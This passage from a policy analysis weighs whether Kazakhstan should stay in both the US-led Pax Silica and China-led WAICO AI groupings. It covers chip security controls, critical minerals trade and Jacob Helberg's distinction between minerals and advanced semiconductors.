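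The same objection applies to leaks of technology. If an American company installed advanced chips in a data centre near Astana, a Chinese contractor could get access to them whether or not Kazakhstan was a member of WAICO. Inspections, staff screening and checks on customers would help more than leaving the organisation. Washington asked the Emirati company G42 for such controls, and based the easier chip rules of July partly on the UAE's cooperation on security. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan has passed legislation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and tracks their movement electronically.

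Reuters describes a larger aim of denying China the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI. The letter would do little to achieve this, because WAICO does not manage trade in minerals, and Kazakhstan could leave it and still sell copper and uranium to Chinese buyers. An agreement to sell more of a metal to Japan or the United States would do more, and Kazakhstan could sign one while belonging to both groups.

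### The case for dealing with both sides

Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning it seeks useful relations with all the large powers instead of an exclusive alliance with one. This is mostly common sense for a country that lies between Russia and China and sells much of its raw material to the West. The policy has worked for years in energy, mining and transport, as The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) points out.

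It also fits what each side offers on AI. The United States has the leading chip designers and plenty of capital. China offers cheap models with downloadable weights, training, and a seat in an organisation that developing countries helped to found. Analysts told Azattyq Asia that Kazakhstan could in theory work with the Americans on infrastructure, semiconductors and minerals, and with the Chinese on regulation, training and AI development.

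Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that Kazakhstan was probably closer to the Chinese approach and that pressuring the country would fail. Karazhanov's reasons were that Americans were moving away from open source, while the Chinese initiative envisaged open source "without restrictions". The second claim is too generous, because Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

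Either supplier may therefore restrict access, which is a better reason to keep both than Karazhanov's trust in one of them. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, companies that could move to Chinese open models had an alternative. A Kazakh company that relied on Chinese models would want an American alternative if Beijing stopped releasing new ones. Neither country's models are much use without chips, and Kazakhstan depends mainly on American designs for the most advanced chips.

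Close partners of the United States have also been reluctant to depend on it entirely. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) described American partners in June as trying to balance support for Washington's plans with the pursuit of technological sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister who was in Washington for the summit, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners. The Emirates have not joined WAICO, so a country can seek this kind of autonomy without belonging to both groups.

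Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026), but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the United States and China. His main reason is that President Trump's policies "might not have staying power". A mine in Kazakhstan would operate for decades, under several American presidents, while China will remain next door. It is therefore risky for Astana to give up a relationship with Beijing to join an initiative that the next administration could drop.

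The immediate consequences also favour staying in both. Leaving WAICO so soon after Tokayev's visit would embarrass the president and offend Beijing. Exclusion from Pax Silica would cut Kazakhstan off from shared investment opportunities, though few of these had produced anything by the autumn. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both had not been a mistake, although Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a red line. He thinks American pressure could easily backfire. The calculation would change if Washington threatened something Kazakhstan already has, such as its uranium sales, but nothing in the reported draft or the unnamed official's comments suggested that.

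### Helberg's distinction between minerals and chips

Jacob Helberg had considered this question in January, six months before WAICO's launch. At the Hudson Institute event, a Japanese journalist asked him whether Vietnam, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Mongolia, which have minerals and good relations with China, were too uncommitted to join Pax Silica. "Probably not," he replied. He said that China would not hesitate to recruit American allies and that a government that wants to compete has to "meet people where they are".

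He added that the answer depended on the kind of partnership. Minerals were "just not that sensitive", unlike semiconductor manufacturing, and Washington worried most about high-end technologies. Earlier in the discussion, he had rejected a purity test for countries that had done business with China, because the United States would "quickly run out of friends". He preferred to "trust but verify", with strict standards and specific safeguards.

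This is more convincing than the draft letter. Nobody can learn how to make an advanced processor from a shipment of tungsten, so a mine needs fewer safeguards than a data centre. American officials could keep Kazakhstan in mining and refining projects, where it is strong, and decide separately whether to trust it with advanced chips. In the passages Reuters quoted, the drafters treated membership as all or nothing.

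Washington would also lose suppliers under a strict rule. Of the five countries in the journalist's question, Indonesia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since joined WAICO. Four of the five Central Asian states have joined too, all of which sent representatives to a meeting with American officials on critical minerals in Astana in June. The State Department has made Indonesia and Vietnam eligible for the second phase of Pax Pass, its cargo-checking project. It would be strange to expel Kazakhstan for joining WAICO while offering American software to other members.

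Helberg's remarks don't prove that he opposed the letter. China had proposed WAICO by January, but he could not have known that a Pax Silica member would help found it three weeks after joining Pax Silica. He also told the audience that partners would have to meet "certain standards", but didn't list them.

His distinction suits Washington better than Astana. The United States needs Kazakhstan mostly for uranium and metals, the less sensitive part of the relationship. Madiyev signed in the hope of data centres, semiconductor components and technology transfer, where American officials would be most suspicious of a WAICO member. A compromise along Helberg's lines would let Kazakhstan stay in both groups, but it might leave the country selling raw materials, which it joined Pax Silica to get away from.
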